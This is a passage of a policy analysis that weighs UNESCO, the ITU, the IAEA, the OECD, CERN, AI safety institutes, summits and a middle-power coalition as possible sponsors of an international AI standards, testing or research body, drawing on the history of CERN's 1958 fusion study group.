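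UNESCO has the best record as a sponsor. It started both CERN and SESAME and did not try to run either afterwards. Nearly every government also accepts its 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. Gabriela Ramos, who supervised the drafting, writes in Perfil that 194 states, including China, adopted it but have applied it unevenly, especially its commitments on transparency, accountability and the rule of law.

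The United States leaves UNESCO on the last day of 2026, which nearly rules UNESCO out as the sponsor of a body that needs American companies to cooperate. UNESCO could still sponsor a laboratory or a training centre for other countries. Its AI staff work mostly on ethics and education, so it would need someone as well connected in AI as Pierre Auger was in physics.

The ITU meets the membership test more easily, since the United States and China both belong to it and take its standards seriously. Since 2017 it has run AI for Good, a yearly meeting in Geneva on uses of AI, and its committees write technical standards on subjects such as the labelling of AI-generated video. Companies can join and take part in this work, though only states vote at its main conferences. American officials have been more patient with the ITU than with most UN bodies, provided that it keeps to technical matters.

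That condition limits what the ITU could sponsor. Its engineers know networks, but few have tested an advanced model for dangerous abilities. Its highest conference meets only every four years, although a smaller council meets annually. The ITU has seldom started organisations that later became independent, so an AI standards body founded there might well remain one of its departments.

The IAEA may not be a good sponsor for an AI body, even though many people want such a body to resemble it. Its AI work concerns nuclear energy, specifically how AI can help run reactors and analyse data, and how reactors can power data centres. Its statute confines the agency to atomic energy, and amending the statute is very slow. Members agreed in 1999 to enlarge the Board of Governors, but 25 years later too few had ratified the amendment for it to take effect.

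The IAEA has readily sponsored new bodies within its field. In 1964, with Italy's support, it opened a centre for theoretical physics in Trieste under Abdus Salam, and UNESCO later took over the administration. Governments also designed the fusion reactor ITER under the agency's auspices before they gave it a treaty of its own. The agency could help an AI body most by training inspectors and explaining how it negotiates access to sensitive sites, and it could do both without sponsoring the body.

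### The OECD and the Global Partnership on AI

The OECD can reach agreement faster than the UN because its members are fewer and more alike. It agreed its AI Principles in May 2019. A month later Gabriela Ramos, the OECD's G20 representative, took them to the Osaka summit, where the G20 adopted principles based on them. As a G20 member, China therefore endorsed ideas drafted in the OECD, which it had not joined.

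In 2020 the OECD began hosting the secretariat of the Global Partnership on AI, which Canada and France had promoted as a meeting place for governments and experts. The partnership initially kept its own membership and expert centres in Montreal and Paris. In 2024 its members merged it with the OECD's AI work, and non-OECD countries now take part on equal terms with OECD members. Ramos counted 46 members in August 2026. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia are members and have also signed the agreement to create WAICO, so the two memberships have been compatible so far.

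Newcomers to the partnership must endorse the OECD's principles. Few governments would object to these broad principles, but the requirement gives newcomers the impression that others have already settled the important questions. China is not a member. The partnership has published expert reports and helped governments compare policies, but it has not set binding rules. It is a useful source of staff and contacts for a standards body, though it has not shown that it can become one.

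The OECD also collects reports of AI incidents, and companies use its system to report how they apply a code of conduct that the G7 agreed in 2023. Both would be a good start for a body that compared national rules.

The OECD also has a good record of letting new bodies govern themselves. Its council set up the International Energy Agency in 1974 with its own governing board. The OECD also houses the secretariat of the Financial Action Task Force, which includes China, but does not control the task force. An AI body could therefore have its offices at the OECD and admit China on equal terms, as long as its founders did not make accepting the OECD's principles a condition of membership.

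### How CERN's fusion group failed

CERN tried to sponsor a new field in 1958, when it set up a study group on fusion. The group never led to a joint programme or laboratory, and *Fusion divided* (Hof, 2025) uses archives in Geneva and London to explain why.

The timing looked good. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union had researched fusion in secret, and in 1958 they published much of their civilian work. Scientists then discovered that the three countries had duplicated one another's experiments and that none was close to a working reactor. Euratom, the new atomic energy community of six European states, had a large budget and wanted to work with CERN. CERN's managers had reason to agree, because their main accelerator was nearly finished and they feared losing its engineers unless they could offer them another project.

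John Adams, who led the construction of that accelerator, worked out a plan for a joint study group with CERN's director-general, Cornelis Bakker, and a Euratom official. In May CERN's scientific advisers raised objections. Werner Heisenberg pointed out that the field would need a costly new machine. The British physicist Patrick Blackett thought it went beyond basic research and could lead to disputes over patents. The advisers eventually accepted the plan on the understanding that the study could leave out practical applications.

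The CERN Council was harder to persuade, because seven of the twelve member states did not belong to Euratom. On 20 June they blocked the proposal. A week later the Council adopted a British version. The group would now review existing work but not do research or issue binding recommendations, and Euratom could only observe. H.L. Verry, who advised CERN on finance, admitted privately that the French and Italians might see this as sabotage.

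Britain had the most advanced fusion programme in Western Europe and little wish to share it. On 3 July, six days after the Council's decision, it signed an agreement with the United States that restored their cooperation on nuclear weapons. It was also planning a national fusion laboratory, later built at Culham, that would compete with a European one. In 1959 it chose Adams, who was then leading the European study, to direct the laboratory.

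The group met three times in Geneva between September 1958 and March 1959, and in its report it advised against a joint laboratory. CERN's leaders then decided that CERN should stay out of a field with commercial and strategic importance. The meetings continued in other cities until 1964. Adams described the group as "more or less a private club with no offices, no officers and no funds".

Hof does not count the episode as a complete failure. Around 250 people attended the ten meetings, many of them new to the subject, and they learned enough about one another's experiments to avoid some duplication. There was also a respectable scientific case against a single laboratory, since nobody knew which type of machine would work and several countries could try different ones. Opinion changed once the experiments became too large for one country, and a joint European machine began operating at Culham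 in 1983.

Advanced AI in 2026 is more like fusion in 1958 than like particle physics in 1951. It is commercially valuable and has military uses, and the states that lead in it have the least reason to share. If CERN proposed to found an AI laboratory, Britain or France could again prefer a national project and use its seat on the Council to keep CERN's role small. The scientific case against a single site is weaker now in one respect, because developers broadly agree that they need very large data centres. But it may still be worth testing different methods of making AI safe in different places.

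### CERN as a host

CERN has been more successful when the project belonged to another organisation. In the 1970s it housed engineers from the European Southern Observatory, an astronomy organisation with its own convention, while they designed a large telescope. The observatory later moved them to Germany.

The most relevant organisation that CERN currently hosts is the Open Quantum Institute, which aims to give people in all countries access to quantum computing. The Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator (GESDA), a Swiss foundation set up in 2019, reviewed 42 emerging scientific topics and identified quantum computing as one that needed international cooperation. According to the institute's *Our journey*, a task force of scientists, diplomats, business leaders and philanthropists began designing the institute in December 2020, and it opened at CERN in March 2024 for a three-year pilot.

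GESDA started the institute and still raises money and handles diplomacy for it. The Swiss bank UBS is the main private supporter. CERN hosts the institute, and at the launch planned to support three or four projects linked to the UN's development goals. CERN's *OQI Framework Agreement*, a template for contracts with partners, names CERN as the contracting party. The institute could therefore start without a treaty or a legal identity of its own, but it depends on CERN for its legal existence. GESDA's *Open Quantum Institute operations kick off at CERN* (2024) describes it as "now part of CERN".

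The pilot ends this month. CERN said at the start that it would prepare a next phase, but the partners do not appear to have announced what will follow. In March 2026 GESDA's director general, Marilyne Andersen, was still promoting the institute in India, which has a seat on its advisory committee (Rediff's *How the Open Quantum Institute Plans to Make Quantum Computing Accessible* (2026)). The institute shows that CERN can take in a small international body within a few years of the first idea, but it is still unknown whether such a body can outgrow its host.

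In 2026, CERN took on another outside project, Open Research Europe, a free publishing platform that the European Commission launched in 2021. CERN supplies the technology, while a consortium of research funders from 11 countries controls policy and editing. The budget for 2026 to 2031 is nearly €17 million, of which the Commission will pay up to €10 million, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's open research platform shifts to CERN-led model amid €17m overhaul*. The funders agreed in advance on who would govern the platform and who would pay for it, and an AI body at CERN would need a similar agreement.

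CERN's main contribution to an AI body would be its neutrality. In *What CERN Brings To Quantum*, Naudts, Koruturk and Harmitt argue that rival quantum companies let CERN test their machines because it sells nothing and publishes what it finds. The three invest in quantum companies, so they benefit from CERN's approval of the field, but their argument is sensible and would apply to tests of AI models too.

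CERN, however, has little money or attention to spare. Its members must decide around 2028 whether to build a new collider whose first stage would cost 15 billion Swiss francs. In 1959 fusion lost out at CERN partly because of plans for larger accelerators, and AI would face the same competition. The founders of an AI body could sensibly ask CERN for a site, legal cover and administrative help, and look elsewhere for the founding conference and the budget.

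### What the campaign for a CERN for AI achieved

European scientists have spent nine years trying to get governments to found an AI laboratory. Anna-Lena Rüland of University College London studied the most persistent group, the Confederation of Laboratories for AI Research in Europe (CAIRNE). Its founders began campaigning in 2017 for a publicly funded central laboratory with a network of research centres around it. They argued that European AI research was too scattered and had too little computing power to keep up with the United States and China.

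Rüland's *How to lobby for large international science projects* identifies three methods that helped CAIRNE. It approached members of the European Parliament, several of whom supported the idea of a laboratory while debating the EU's AI Act. Its founders wrote many newspaper articles and gave interviews, which reached people outside the field. They also organised events for researchers, think tanks and the public, which were probably the most important method. Throughout, they presented the laboratory as too expensive for any one country and useful to researchers in all of them.

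The name attracted attention but also opposition. Another group of leading researchers, ELLIS, wanted a network modelled on the European Molecular Biology Laboratory and was competing for the same limited EU money. Critics pointed out that AI researchers can use computers remotely, whereas physicists have to bring their detectors to the collider. They also thought the politics of the 1950s were too different from today's for the comparison to be useful. Rüland notes the irony that the molecular biology laboratory's own supporters had once promoted it as a CERN for biology. She recommends a central site with several regional centres, partly because more governments would then see some of the money spent at home.

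The campaign did reach the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, who proposed a European AI Research Council that would pool resources much as CERN does. In EMBL's *A European strategy for AI in science* (2025), CERN and its sister laboratories offered their expertise but did not offer to found anything. The Commission's project, RAISE, mainly connects existing researchers and facilities. The German science news service idw reports that a supporting project will draw up a research agenda for RAISE and coordinate work across Europe.

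In February 2026 CAIRNE's leaders, Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, were still calling for a single research centre and warning against diluting or repackaging the idea, according to CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026). Other scientists have proposed their own versions. Tremolada, in Il Sole 24 Ore, describes a manifesto from Bologna that calls for a compact public centre and whose signatories include Yann LeCun.

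CAIRNE got its idea onto the political agenda but did not get the laboratory. Its members were researchers with little time or money for lobbying, and the field was divided. They also had no existing organisation to sponsor the proposal. CERN's physicists had Auger, who could call a conference of governments in UNESCO's name once the design was ready. CAIRNE could only ask the Commission to act, and the Commission was free to keep the slogan and choose a cheaper project.

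### Safety institutes and summits

An AI body could also start from a network rather than an existing organisation. Britain and the United States set up national AI safety institutes after the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, and several other governments followed. An international network of these institutes began work in 2024. Its members include Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada, Kenya and the EU, but not China. It has since dropped "safety" from its name and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

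Unlike any of the six organisations, the network has staff who test advanced models for a living. Its members have run joint tests, including one on AI agents in 2025, to find out whether they get the same results from the same model. A standards body would need this kind of work. *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) proposes linking the institutes to the UN's scientific panel so that they can agree on what to measure and how. Rebecca Finlay heads the Partnership on AI, a non-profit group that includes companies, and wrote this as co-leader of a session at the UN Dialogue, so she was also promoting the UN's process. It is still a good idea, because the panel has wide political backing and the institutes have laboratories, and each lacks what the other has.

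The network would make a poor sponsor. It has no treaty or joint budget, and each institute answers to its own government. Ramos notes that the American institute has turned from safety towards national security and competitiveness. The American government was also able to cut the British institute off from new models for weeks.

The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in 2023 and have since been held in South Korea, France and India. Switzerland will host the next one in Geneva in June 2027. They bring together heads of government, company leaders and scientists, and both the United States and China have taken part. A summit could found a body with one paragraph in its declaration, as the G7 did with the FATF. But the series has no permanent secretariat, so each host chooses the agenda. The theme changed from safety at Bletchley Park to "action" in Paris and "impact" in New Delhi. In Paris,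 the United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration.

The Geneva summit would be a good occasion to launch something governments had already negotiated, but someone has to prepare the text first. The six months left are enough to agree on a mandate and a provisional secretariat, though hardly enough for a treaty.

### A coalition of middle powers

The governments behind the Norwegian and Finnish appeal could do that preparation, and they can act fast. Støre said that Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, replied to his text message within ten minutes: "Of course. We're in." *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) also reports that Carney has proposed a global "technology stability" body to help set norms and limits.

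These countries are often called middle powers. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that none of them alone can match American or Chinese AI, but that together they can keep some choice. LaForge and Orr suggest more practical steps: pooling money for safety research, sharing testing facilities and setting up a common system for monitoring incidents. Middle powers could do all of this without American or Chinese permission, and it would give a later organisation staff and equipment from its first day.

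The coalition lacks some important countries. Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) notes that Japan and India were not among the original signatories. Chatham House, in *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026), urges Britain, which is also absent, to help coordinate the others. Britain has the most experienced testing institute, but its access to American models makes it cautious about joining anything that would annoy Washington.

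The members may also want different things. They include democracies and authoritarian governments, and some care more about getting AI than about restricting it. The Government of the Netherlands' later *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) opens with the economic benefits of AI and the conditions for adopting it safely. It says that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone, which is true but does not settle who should begin.

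Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil-rights group AlgorithmWatch, thinks the whole effort is a distraction. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports that he told the news agency AWP a global agreement would take years, while the EU and the United States could already prosecute companies under existing law. He is right about the delay, and enforcing existing law would be useful in any case. But enforcement depends on the same US government that opposes new limits, and it does nothing for countries whose courts cannot reach the companies.

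### Which sponsor for which job

The UN already sponsors a panel to assess the science, and a second panel would mostly duplicate it. The safety institutes could supply test results, and the OECD could supply incident reports. But the UN cannot provide access to unpublished information, because only companies and their governments can grant it.

A standards body would do best with more than one sponsor. A group of leaders could create it at a summit, the OECD could house the secretariat, and the safety institutes could draft the tests. The ITU could handle narrower technical matters, such as how AI systems identify themselves to one another. This arrangement would be quick and competent, but developing countries would see it as another club of rich states unless they helped write the first standards. Its only power over the United States or China would come from its members' markets and supply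 chains.

No single candidate can sponsor verification of the most advanced AI. The IAEA knows how to inspect and the UN can give an agreement legitimacy, but the United States and China must first agree on what inspectors may see. Meanwhile, middle powers can test inspection methods on data centres in their own territory, though this would leave the largest American and Chinese sites unchecked.

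A joint laboratory needs a small group of wealthy governments, so the EU or a coalition including Canada, Japan and South Korea would be a better sponsor than any UN agency. CERN could host it, and UNESCO's old method of letting scientists design the project before diplomats negotiate would still work. The laboratory could do serious safety research, but it would need far more money than these governments have offered so far to match the leading companies' computing power, and it would depend on those companies for access to their newest models.

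The UN agencies have the right members for sharing access to AI, but they have almost nothing to share. The Open Quantum Institute suggests one way around this, in which a foundation brings in a donor, a respected laboratory hosts the work, and researchers from poorer countries apply with projects. A similar arrangement for AI could start within a year or two. It would help hundreds of researchers, but the governments that signed WAICO's agreement want computing power and models for whole economies. Only the United States, China and their companies can supply those on that scale, and either government could later withdraw them.
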